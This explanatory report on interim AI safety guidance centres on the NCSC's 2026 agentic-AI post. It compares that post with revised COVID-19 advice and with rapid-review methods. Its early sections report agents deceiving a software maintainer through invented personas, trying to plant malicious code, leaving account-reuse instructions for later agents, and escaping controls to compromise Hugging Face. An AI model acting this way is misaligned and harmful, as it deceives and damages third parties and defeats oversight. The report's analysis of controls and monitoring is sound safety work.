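# Interim Safety Guidance for Fast-Moving AI Deployments

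## What interim safety guidance is

Interim safety guidance is advice that an official body issues on incomplete evidence and says it expects to replace. Public health agencies often issue it in the first weeks of an outbreak, and bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do the same. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a blog post on the risks of AI agents. These are systems built on AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human supervision. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called the post interim advice and was still developing the formal guidance that would eventually replace it.

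Several incidents lay behind it. The best documented took place at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber security exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* and a monthly round-up by the law firm Walker Morris (2026) link the NCSC's post to this incident. Axios' *The scramble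 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes another incident that summer, in which agents at OpenAI escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to *Cyber roundup* (2026), a bulletin from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the post is for people who design and run the environments in which agents work, in companies of every size and in the public sector. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of its recommendations. An organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and write down what the agent must never do. It should run the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, refuse network connections by default, and issue few credentials, all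 of them short-lived. It should not rely only on the model's built-in safeguards or careful prompting. For higher-risk uses, a named person or group should be accountable for the agent and monitor it in real time. Staff should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean cutting network access as well as stopping the program.

One of these measures is a mild suggestion about timing. In Turner's paraphrase, organisations "may initially want to run experiments during office hours", when more people are around to oversee them, and extend the activity to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This can be restated as a recommendation that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system rather than builds it) could either follow or ignore: new autonomous agents should run only in staffed hours until their controls have proved effective. This staffed-hours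 recommendation is firmer than the NCSC's wording and also wider, since it covers all new agents and not just experiments. It is a good test case for interim guidance because a deployer gives something up by following it and because later evidence could show it to be wrong.

The NCSC warned that effective practice was likely to change as the technology matured and the evidence grew, but apparently did not say when. The accounts by Turner and Mascellino mention no review date, expiry date, or grades for the evidence behind individual recommendations. CIR Magazine adds only that the advice rests on the NCSC's own research into agents. Nothing therefore indicates whether the office-hours suggestion is as well supported as the advice to refuse network connections by default, which is a long-established practice in computer security. By early December 2026, fifteen weeks on, the formal guidance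 had apparently not appeared and the post was still in place.

### How it differs from other official documents

A consultation draft is provisional, like interim guidance, but it is published for comment. From 22 October to 31 December 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency consulted the public on an addendum about securing AI agents before publishing it, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems*. During those ten weeks, a firm could read the text and prepare, but the agency was not yet advising anyone to act on it. The NCSC, by contrast, meant its post for use on the day it appeared.

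A warning may do little more than report a danger. The NCSC issued one on 4 August, sixteen days before the post. In it, Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, called the recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" and asked for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. Companies could learn from the statement that agents needed watching, but very little about how to set one up.

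Emergency orders and binding rules can force organisations to comply, which the NCSC cannot do. The NCSC's slide presentation *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the agency as the UK's technical authority on cyber security and "not a policy department or a regulator". An emergency order lets a government stop an activity at short notice, usually for a limited time. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 UK ministers were exploring powers that could be used this way, to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A binding rule takes longer to make and to change. The European Commission began to enforce transparency duties under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, but Walker Morris notes that the Act's rules on high-risk systems will now apply only from December 2027. Legislators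 need new legislation to move such a date, whereas the NCSC can replace a blog post in an afternoon.

Finally, a technical standard sets requirements precise enough to check a product or process against, and standards organisations usually take months or years to agree on one. The staffed-hours recommendation would fail as a standard because it includes no definition of a staffed hour and no method for establishing that a control is effective.

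Under this definition, whether advice is interim depends on what its issuer says when publishing it, which can produce awkward results. If the NCSC's formal guidance never arrived and its post were still online in 2030, the post would still be interim guidance, because the NCSC would still be telling readers to expect a replacement. But the label would be much less useful, since readers could not tell whether the evidence was still missing or the agency had turned to other work. Adding a date requirement to the definition could help, but it would exclude the NCSC's post, the clearest recent example in the field. It therefore seems better to count undated advice as interim guidance and treat the missing date as a fault.

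Advice that its issuer presents as settled and then replaces within months falls outside the definition. Its evidence may have been just as thin as the NCSC's, but nobody told the reader to expect a change. This exclusion is worth keeping because a deployer who has rewritten contracts on the strength of "final" advice has a grievance that a forewarned deployer lacks. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. In May, the NCSC co-authored the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with that agency and four others, three months before issuing interim advice on much the same subject. Living guidelines, whose issuers update single recommendations as evidence arrives, are also hard to classify because any part may change, but no replacement for the whole is planned.

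### Deep uncertainty

Evidence can be incomplete in different ways, which affect what an issuer can honestly promise. A motor insurer faces risk with known odds. It does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but it knows within narrow limits how many will. Doctors testing a new drug face an ordinary gap in data. They lack the odds at first, but they know what to measure and that a larger trial will measure it better.

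In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described a harder condition, deep uncertainty. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to assign to its key quantities, or the value to place on the possible outcomes. *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), by Warren Walker and colleagues, set out a scale from complete knowledge to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty, such as sampling error, lies towards the complete-knowledge end, and probabilities describe it adequately. Scenario uncertainty is further along the scale. Analysts can list plausible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how probable each one is. Under recognised ignorance, they know that they do not understand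 even the basic relationships. Deep uncertainty corresponds roughly to scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance.

A practical way to tell deep uncertainty from a gap in data is to ask whether more data of the same kind would resolve it. Agents overstepped in ten of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent draws from a single process, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. Another thousand runs would narrow it considerably, but the result would still describe one exercise, with the filters off and the internet open. The runs also differed by model. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages, with instructions for reusing its accounts, that later agents found and followed. AISI writes that it "cannot yet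 say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts, and repeating the exercise would not answer that question.

The staffed-hours recommendation looks like advice given under deep uncertainty, as Lempert and his co-authors define it. There is no agreed model of when an agent will overstep. AISI names several contributing causes, including task difficulty and faulty prompts that led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but it adds that other agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. Its staff are also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. For these reasons there are no probabilities to work from, and any estimates might not stay accurate. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and by its own account it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In the autumn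 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, so it evidently considers the science unsettled.

The parties would also disagree about the value of the outcomes if they met. A deployer who switches agents off at six in the evening loses work. Someone an agent deceives at midnight is likely to be a stranger to that deployer, as the open-source maintainer was to AISI. The two have little reason to agree on how many hours of lost work one prevented deception is worth.

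Other parts of the recommendation are better supported. The NCSC distinguishes three kinds of agents: those whose actions people approve beforehand, those that people watch and can interrupt, and those that run with no human review. Staffed hours plainly matter for agents that people are supposed to watch. Data on how much they matter is missing, but a deployer can easily collect it by running drills that time the gap between alert and shutdown at noon and at midnight. For an agent that only makes suggestions, or does one tightly limited task, the familiar methods of managing software risk may well be enough.

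The AISI incident offers mixed evidence on the value of staffed hours. The agents' activity took place between Saturday 25 and Tuesday 28 July 2026. After a security alert on Tuesday morning, the evaluation team was reading the agent's activity within minutes, and staff had ended every run within the hour. This suggests that having staff at work helps. But no alert came on Monday, which was also a working day. AISI says that its security team caught the traffic after the fact, through general monitoring, and that it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Without such monitoring, staffed hours would probably have helped AISI little.

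Deep uncertainty again affects the recommendation's last clause, which says when the restriction may end. Controls that work against this year's agents may fail against next year's, and there is no agreed test of whether they will. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If such procedures prove reliable, the advice could become unnecessary, because it will matter much less whether anyone is in the office.

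### Who issues the advice and who reads it

The term AI safety body covers any public institute, agency or regulator that tests AI systems or advises on their safe use. AISI is an institute that produces evidence about models by testing them, though pre-deployment testing in the UK remains voluntary. The NCSC and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency are technical agencies that turn this kind of evidence into advice. The European Commission acts as a regulator when it enforces the AI Act. METR, which AISI wants to review its incident, also evaluates AI systems, but the term excludes it because it is a private nonprofit. The roles of safety body and deployer can overlap uncomfortably. In July AISI was in effect both, because its own staff had started the agents that went astray.

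The readers of interim guidance differ more than its issuers do. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI know their models better than any agency does, so a safety body helps them mostly by providing evidence of failures they had not seen. Deployers need instructions, but they vary enormously, and the staffed-hours recommendation suits a bank with a security team far better than a five-person firm where nobody watches the agent at any hour. The public can do nothing about sandboxes or credentials, though a misbehaving agent may approach some of them, such as volunteer maintainers of open-source software. AISI therefore simply advises people and businesses to keep up basic cyber security and take care when checking code from outside.

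Many deployers probably get interim guidance second-hand, with parts left out or changed. Walker Morris told its clients that formal guidance would replace the NCSC's post, but ICAEW's summary for accountants mentions neither the coming replacement nor the interim label. Only Turner's account includes the suggestion about office hours; those by Mascellino, CIR Magazine, ICAEW and Walker Morris omit it. ICAEW also told its readers that, with more capable agents, human vigilance is "more crucial than technical barriers". AISI had made nearly the opposite point, writing that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

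## Public health advice that was issued early and later revised

The NCSC's post is too recent to have a history of revision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, public health agencies issued and then changed much provisional advice, and most of the original documents survive. Five of the best-known changes concern masks, airborne spread, a malaria drug, the cleaning of surfaces and two vaccines.

### Masks for the public

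In January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that healthy people did not need masks, because it had no evidence that masks protected them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave similar advice. On 29 February Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said that masks were not effective for the general public and that shortages would put health workers at risk. These two reasons are hard to reconcile unless masks help health workers more than the public. Training and a good fit might explain such a difference, but Adams mentioned neither in the tweet.

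WHO labelled its *Advice on the use of masks in the community*, dated 19 March 2020, "interim guidance" and promised in the text to revise it as more data became available.

The CDC moved first. On 3 April, its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* advised people to cover their faces in shops and other places where they could not easily keep apart, and to leave medical masks for health workers. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. All seven studies it listed dealt with infection and spread, and none tested whether cloth stops the virus, so the CDC had changed its view of who might be infectious, not of how well masks work. One of the studies had been public since 30 January and another since 21 February. Adams admitted on 3 April that the government's guidance "has been confusing to the American people", according to Live Science's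 *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, said another reason for the earlier advice was that masks had been in very short supply and officials wanted health workers to have them.

On 6 April 2020, WHO wrote that there was no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community. By 5 June, in *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), it advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks in specific settings, such as public transport, wherever the virus was spreading in the community. WHO acknowledged that it still had no direct evidence that universal masking worked. It based the change on studies of spread before symptoms, observational evidence from several countries, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of physical distancing.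 In effect, WHO now required less evidence before recommending a cheap precaution. Later research did not clearly show that the old advice was wrong and the new advice right. When Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested mask promotion in Bangladeshi villages in 2021, surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by about 11%, but cloth masks had no clear effect.

A second American reversal came a year later. On 13 May 2021 the CDC revised its *Interim Public Health Recommendations for Fully Vaccinated People* to say that they could go without masks in most indoor places. It relied on studies showing that the vaccines prevented most infections, including those without symptoms. Nearly all the data came from before the Delta variant became common in the United States. On 27 July the CDC advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors again wherever transmission was substantial or high. Its main new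 evidence was an outbreak in Massachusetts with 469 recorded cases, 74% of them in fully vaccinated people, who carried about as much viral material as the unvaccinated cases. Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, defended both decisions as following the science, and said in July that the virus had changed. That is a fair defence of the July decision, but the May advice also relied on unvaccinated people to keep their masks on when nobody in a shop could tell who they were, and no vaccine study had tested whether they would.

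### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, WHO tweeted that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". The image in the tweet, WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020), explained that infected people expel droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised keeping one metre apart and disinfecting surfaces. A longer version, WHO's *Fact Check*, called the contrary message on social media "INCORRECT". Neither version indicated that the advice was provisional.

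WHO's technical staff had been more careful. In *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief first published the day before the tweet, WHO accepted that airborne spread might be possible during procedures such as intubation. It acknowledged that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. It also called the brief interim guidance, promised updates, and set it to expire after two years.

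Its main evidence was an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that did not report airborne transmission. Donald Milton, an aerosol scientist, objected on the day of the tweet (Michigan Public, 2020). He said field investigators cannot tell infection by droplets from infection by aerosols at short range. If he was right, even a very large count of cases could provide no evidence about which of the two had caused the infections.

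WHO also held airborne and surface spread to different standards of evidence. It discounted traces of viral RNA in the air because RNA does not prove that live virus is present. Yet it supported its statement that surfaces might spread the virus by citing a hospital study that had found RNA on surfaces and had not tried to grow the virus.

WHO corrected its advice in stages. In July 2020 Milton and Lidia Morawska published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for agencies to recognise airborne transmission. Days later WHO issued a ten-page brief that allowed for some aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, though according to WHYY's *WHO*, the agency considered aerosols unlikely to be a significant source. WHO accepted longer-range spread on its public question-and-answer page in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" there in December 2021. A later copy of the page, WHO's *Coronavirus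 disease (COVID-19)*, published as evidence by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry in 2025, says aerosols can stay suspended or travel "farther than conversational distance".

WHO's defence rests partly on the different meanings of "airborne". In infection control, the word traditionally meant a disease such as measles, which travels far on very small particles and requires special rooms and respirators. Many aerosol scientists use it for anything a person inhales. WHO's 2024 *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens that transmit through the air* accepts that these differences may have contributed to misleading information, and CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens that spread through the air* describes WHO and the CDC as reluctant to use terms such as "airborne" well into the pandemic. The difference in usage explains the brief better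 than the tweet, whose readers had no reason to know the technical meaning. Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, conceded in 2022 that the agency should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

Others repeated WHO's denial that the COVID-19 virus was airborne. In April 2020 the Philippine news site Rappler cited WHO when it rated a viral claim of airborne spread as false. The post that made the claim also told everyone to wear a mask everywhere.

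### Hydroxychloroquine

On the day of WHO's tweet, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the emergency use of two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for some patients in hospital with COVID-19. An emergency use authorisation permits a treatment without recommending it, but this one came with suggested doses, so doctors could reasonably take it as advice. The law requires the FDA to find it "reasonable to believe" that a product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

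The FDA's withdrawal memorandum (2020) gives the agency's original grounds for authorising the drugs. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report from China described improvement in about 100 patients compared with an unspecified control group. A French survey of 20 patients found less virus after six days, but without random assignment. Several national treatment guidelines already mentioned the drugs. Former officials told the Pulitzer Center that this evidence fell below the standard of earlier emergency authorisations for treatments. The European Medicines Agency wanted the drugs used only in trials and national emergency programmes.

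The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Health Care Providers* (2020) was franker than most advice that spring. It told doctors that the best dose was unknown, that scientific information was limited and that the suggested dose might change. It also required them to report serious side effects within seven days. Little of this reached the public. According to *Transparency too little, too late?*, many news outlets and presidential tweets called the authorisation an "approval", which led people to overestimate how safe and effective the drug was.

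The FDA's leadership received warnings within weeks. Clyburn (2021), a letter from the Democratic chair of a House of Representatives subcommittee, quotes messages to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, from his deputy, Amy Abernethy. On 13 April she told him that a Brazilian trial had stopped after more patients died on a high dose of chloroquine. That dose was higher than the FDA's, so the result did not establish whether the FDA's dose was safe. The agency warned the public about heart rhythm problems on 24 April and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, nine weeks after Abernethy's message.

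By the time the FDA revised its advice on hydroxychloroquine, it had better trials. In one, with 150 patients, the virus cleared at a similar rate with and without the drug. In RECOVERY, a British trial with more than 4,600 patients in this comparison, the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA had also found a flaw in the early evidence. Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine accumulate inside cells, so lung tissue contains a lot of them. The early papers compared that high total with the concentration that worked in a dish and concluded that ordinary doses would be enough, but the dish figure measured the drug in the fluid around the cells. The FDA's pharmacologists compared it with the free drug outside cells in the body, which reviewers could have done in March. They found that the authorised doses were far too low and that doses high enough to work would have been toxic.

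The FDA defended the authorisation on the grounds that doctors were already using the drugs widely, which threatened supplies for patients with lupus and for the trials. It had limited the authorisation to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Hospital patients were more likely to benefit, and staff could watch them more closely for side effects. Pharmafile's *FDA revokes emergency approval of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine* (2020) quotes Anand Shah, a deputy commissioner, as saying that such decisions "may evolve" as the agency learns more.

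### Cleaning surfaces

In the spring of 2020 the CDC advised households, schools and businesses to clean and disinfect frequently touched surfaces daily. A laboratory study by Neeltje van Doremalen and colleagues had found live virus on plastic and steel for up to three days. The CDC also said that touching a surface was probably not the main way the virus spread, but it gave the instruction to disinfect much more prominence.

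Virus can survive on a laboratory surface, but it causes infection only if enough live virus passes to a hand, and then to the eyes, nose or mouth, before it decays. On 5 April 2021 the CDC estimated that each contact with a contaminated surface generally carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection. It now advised that cleaning once a day was usually enough, with disinfectant needed mainly after someone infected had been in the room. The agency attributed the change to risk models and field studies that had not existed a year earlier. Direct proof for or against surface transmission is still scarce, because people who share surfaces usually share air as well.

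New York's transit authority expected to spend close to $380 million a year on pandemic cleaning, a precaution that had seemed to cost almost nothing. Calls to US poison centres about cleaners and disinfectants were about 20% higher in the first three months of 2020 than in the same months of 2019.

### The vaccine pauses

Germany changed its age recommendation for the AstraZeneca vaccine twice in nine weeks. In late January 2021, its vaccine committee recommended the vaccine only for people under 65, because the main trials had included just 660 participants above that age. On 4 March, with new data from Britain, the committee recommended it for all adults. On 15 March, the government paused its use after regulators found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. The European Medicines Agency judged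 on 18 March that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and vaccination resumed the next day. On 30 March, the committee restricted its recommendation to people aged 60 and over because the clots mostly affected younger adults.

On 13 April, the CDC and FDA recommended that the United States pause use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of similar clots, all in women under 50, from more than 6.8 million doses. Officials called the pause a precaution and said they expected it to last days. They acted quickly partly because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could make this kind worse. The agencies ended the pause after ten days, having found 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and added a warning.

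The danger was real, and both countries later narrowed the use of these vaccines further. It is harder to judge whether the pauses were right. Germany stopped vaccinating at the start of a new wave of infection, and its health minister, Jens Spahn, defended the decision as purely precautionary. WHO and the European regulator had advised countries to continue vaccinating.

### Why the advice changed

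These decisions went wrong, or went out of date, for different reasons, and most of them for more than one.

| Advice | How long it stood | Causes of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people do not need masks (WHO) | About four months | Absence of evidence read as evidence of no effect; new evidence; late correction |
| The public should not buy masks (US officials) | Five weeks | The same, with supply presented as science |
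| Vaccinated people can unmask (CDC) | 75 days | New evidence; advice stretched beyond its evidence |
| COVID-19 is not airborne (WHO) | 13 months | Absence of evidence read as evidence of no effect; late correction |
| Hydroxychloroquine may work (FDA) | 79 days | Advice stretched beyond its evidence; new evidence; probably political pressure |
| Disinfect surfaces daily (CDC) | About a year | Advice stretched beyond its evidence; late correction |
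| Pause AstraZeneca (Germany) | Four days | New evidence |
| Pause Johnson & Johnson (US) | Ten days | New evidence |

Agencies nearly always cite new evidence when they revise advice, because it is the only cause that brings them no blame. New evidence explains the vaccine pauses and the CDC's July 2021 advice well, but it only partly explains other revisions. Some of the "recent studies" behind the CDC's mask advice were many weeks old, and the FDA wrote that it had re-evaluated information already available at the time of the authorisation.

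People acting in good faith can easily mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of no effect. German experts wrote, accurately, that they had too little data on the AstraZeneca vaccine in older people. In the same week, President Emmanuel Macron of France called the vaccine "quasi-ineffective" for people over 65. Deployers could make a similar mistake with the staffed-hours recommendation. A company that doesn't monitor its agents overnight might conclude from the lack of recorded incidents that they behave well at night.

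Motives are the hardest cause to establish. Fauci's account confirms that concerns about supply influenced the early American advice on masks, although officials had presented it as a matter of effectiveness. Limited supply is a good reason for such advice, but officials were wrong to give a different one. WHO did better in June 2020, when it stated openly that its experts had considered the cost and availability of respirators for health workers.

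President Trump publicly called hydroxychloroquine a "game changer" before the FDA authorised it. Clyburn's letter documents heavy White House pressure on the FDA afterwards, including attempts to undo the revocation, but does not prove that pressure produced the original decision. In WHYY's *Whistleblower*, the health department says that Rick Bright, whose agency requested the authorisation, asked for it himself, while Bright says that he insisted on limiting it to certain patients. Two former FDA chief scientists warned in April 2020 that political advocacy around the drug threatened public confidence, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Pressure to Endorse Use of Unproven Drugs for COVID-19 Threatens Public Confidence* (2020).

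The clearest example of overselling came in August 2020, when Hahn announced an authorisation for another treatment, plasma from recovered patients, and said it would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. The 35% was the relative difference in deaths between patients who received plasma rich in antibodies and those who received weaker plasma. The absolute difference was about five patients in 100, and Hahn later apologised.

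Stretched advice applies a sound finding to a different setting. For example, the CDC recommended disinfecting schools daily based on laboratory findings about the virus on steel. The staffed-hours recommendation, which is broader than the NCSC's suggestion, could be criticized for the same reason.

Corrections took from four days to more than a year, and the quality of the first evidence does not explain the difference. Regulators corrected their vaccine advice quickly because they already had systems for counting side effects and knew roughly how many clots to expect. WHO had no comparable measure for airborne spread. It asked for high-quality research, including randomised trials, without saying what weaker evidence would lead it to change its advice.

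### What official inquiries concluded

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, criticised late action more than changed advice in its first two reports. In July 2024 it found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, that groupthink had weakened the advice to ministers, and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent. In its November 2025 report on political decisions, the Inquiry called the response "too little, too late". It used modelling to estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and some scientists have disputed it.

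Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry, which reported in October 2024, accepted that governments had to act on precaution while they knew little. It criticised them for being too slow to start weighing benefits against harms as evidence accumulated, and for often failing to publish the evidence and reasoning behind their decisions. It concluded that trust had fallen and that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again.

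In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response to COVID-19 for WHO's member states, thought that WHO could have told countries in January 2020 to assume the virus was spreading between people, before it had proof.

American findings on COVID-19 advice divide by party. The House subcommittee chaired by Democrat James Clyburn concentrated on interference by the Trump administration, while its Republican-led successor reported in December 2024 that the advice on masks and on keeping six feet apart had lacked scientific support. The British, Australian and international reviews are the better guide, and none of them treats a change of advice as a fault in itself.

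### Advice that held

All five cases were selected because the advice changed, so they cannot show how often early advice turns out to be wrong or which features predict failure. For example, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence, but to judge whether weak evidence predicts failure, a reader would also need to know how much other advice began with weak evidence and lasted.

The revocation rate for the FDA's emergency authorisations depends heavily on which authorisations are counted. The FDA issued more than 400 during the pandemic, according to The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Corners on COVID-19 Treatments?* (2023), but most were for tests and equipment. *Role of CTSA institutes and academic medical centers in facilitating preapproval access* counts over 300 for diagnostic tests by January 2021 and only "a handful" for drugs and biological products. One revocation is a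 high rate among that handful, though it would be an excellent record among 400.

Counting documents instead of recommendations also gives a misleading measure of how much advice changed. WHO's mask guidance of June 2020 reversed its advice to the public but kept its advice on distancing, hand washing and which masks health workers should wear. And advice can remain unchanged because nobody has checked it. The same document still described droplets and contact as the main routes of transmission.

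Some early decisions held up. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and gave it full approval on 23 August 2021, as *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* records. Large trials supported that decision, and the FDA had asked companies to wait until half the participants had two months of follow-up. The antiviral remdesivir also went from emergency authorisation to full approval in the United States, although WHO changed its recommendation on the drug more than once.

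Two other pieces of advice were issued on much less evidence. In March 2020 Japan's expert panel advised people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close conversation, after tracing clusters of cases to such settings. The advice did not depend on knowing whether droplets or aerosols carried the virus, and it remained sound when scientists' understanding of transmission changed. On 30 December 2020 the UK's medical advisers extended the gap between vaccine doses from about three weeks to as many as twelve, so that more people could get a first dose quickly. Pfizer objected that its trial had not tested a gap that long. Later studies found that the longer interval produced a stronger antibody response.

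## Rapid reviews: gathering enough evidence in days or weeks

When agencies issued early pandemic advice, on masks and hydroxychloroquine for example, some of the evidence that would have improved it already existed. A quick, orderly search can help an agency avoid overlooking such evidence, though it cannot make up for research that hasn't been done.

The standard way to gather research is a systematic review, which aims to find and assess every study relevant to a question, using methods chosen in advance. This is slow, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks from registering a review's protocol to publishing the results. At that pace, a review begun on the day of the NCSC's post would appear in December 2027.

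### From a full review to a rapid one

A full review begins with a precise question. In medicine, reviewers usually specify the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcomes that matter. They then write a protocol with rules for including studies, so they cannot change them later to suit the results. A search specialist goes through several databases and looks for unpublished work. Two people independently read every title and abstract, then the full text of each study that might qualify, and settle their disagreements. They extract the data and judge each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design or conduct distorted its result. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Finally, they rate the certainty of the evidence and publish their methods in enough detail for others to check.

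A rapid review follows the same sequence with less work at each step. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026) explains the current guidance from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research. A rapid review may take up to six months. It suits an urgent decision and a narrow question if the team is skilled and the people who want the review accept its shortcuts. Each shortcut can introduce its own kind of mistake.

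| Step | Rapid version | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Narrow scope, with no more than seven main outcomes | Overlooks a harm or a group outside the scope |
| Search | At least two databases, often with limits on date or language | Misses studies, especially unpublished ones |
| Selection | Two people screen about a fifth of the records, then one continues alone | Rejects relevant studies |
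| Data extraction | One person extracts only the key data and another checks | Leaves out details that would explain a result |
| Risk of bias | One person judges and another checks | Gives a weak study too much weight |
| Synthesis | A written summary, with a meta-analysis if time allows | Leaves the size of an effect vague |

Garritty and colleagues suggest that two screeners should score at least 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, before one of them takes over. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Because most search results are irrelevant, screeners can agree often by chance. If each rejected 95% of records, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of 0.47, and they would need to agree on about 98% to reach 0.80.

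Marshall and colleagues simulated the effect of search shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews. They removed the studies that each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the main result. Searching only PubMed, a free index of medical research, affected results the least. In about 10% of reviews, it changed the estimated effect by at least 20% or left no studies to combine. Searching only the previous five years left no studies in 48% of reviews, and relying on the largest trial alone changed the estimate by 30% or more in 34%. The errors had no consistent direction. But when a shortcut changed a result's statistical significance, it most often made a significant result non-significant, which readers may mistake for evidence of no effect.

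*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using a single screener saves about 60% of the screening time. It also describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, while two people missed 3%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that a single screener misses a median of 5% of relevant studies, with a range from 0% to 58%, and cites one analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six tests.

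### How often the conclusions differ

A missed study may not change a review's conclusion, so it is more useful to compare the conclusions of rapid and full reviews, though few people have done this. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* describes 21 cases in which the Scottish Medicines Consortium carried out a rapid review and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England, carried out a full one. They reached similar verdicts in 20. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 other pairs, two of which had importantly different conclusions. That is 12.5%, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 38%. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* mentions a rapid review that concluded potato peel worked as a treatment for burns and a full review that concluded it didn't, although both teams had searched the same period.

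*Trading certainty for speed*, an international survey, found that decision-makers and guideline developers would give up some validity for a faster answer. The median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer, according to Marshall and colleagues. Rapid reviews may meet that standard for drug treatments, but the comparisons are too small to confirm it.

Rapid reviews may do worse on questions of public policy than on medical ones. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) tested a minimal search with a single screener three times on each of three topics. The Cochrane reviewers who had written the full reviews then judged whether they would have reached the same conclusions from the studies found. For two cancer treatments, they would have in all six attempts, though they would have been less certain about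 one treatment. On the third topic, cash payments to poor households, two of the three attempts found too little evidence for any conclusion, and none found even half of the 21 relevant studies. All the studies missing from the electronic search were either grey literature (reports published outside journals) or in journals that PubMed does not index. Much of the evidence on AI agents is grey literature, so an AI safety body should expect its searches to resemble the one on cash payments.

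A full review is not always more reliable than a rapid one. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic* assessed the first 18 systematic reviews published after the outbreak began and rated confidence in all of them "critically low".

### WHO's methods in an emergency

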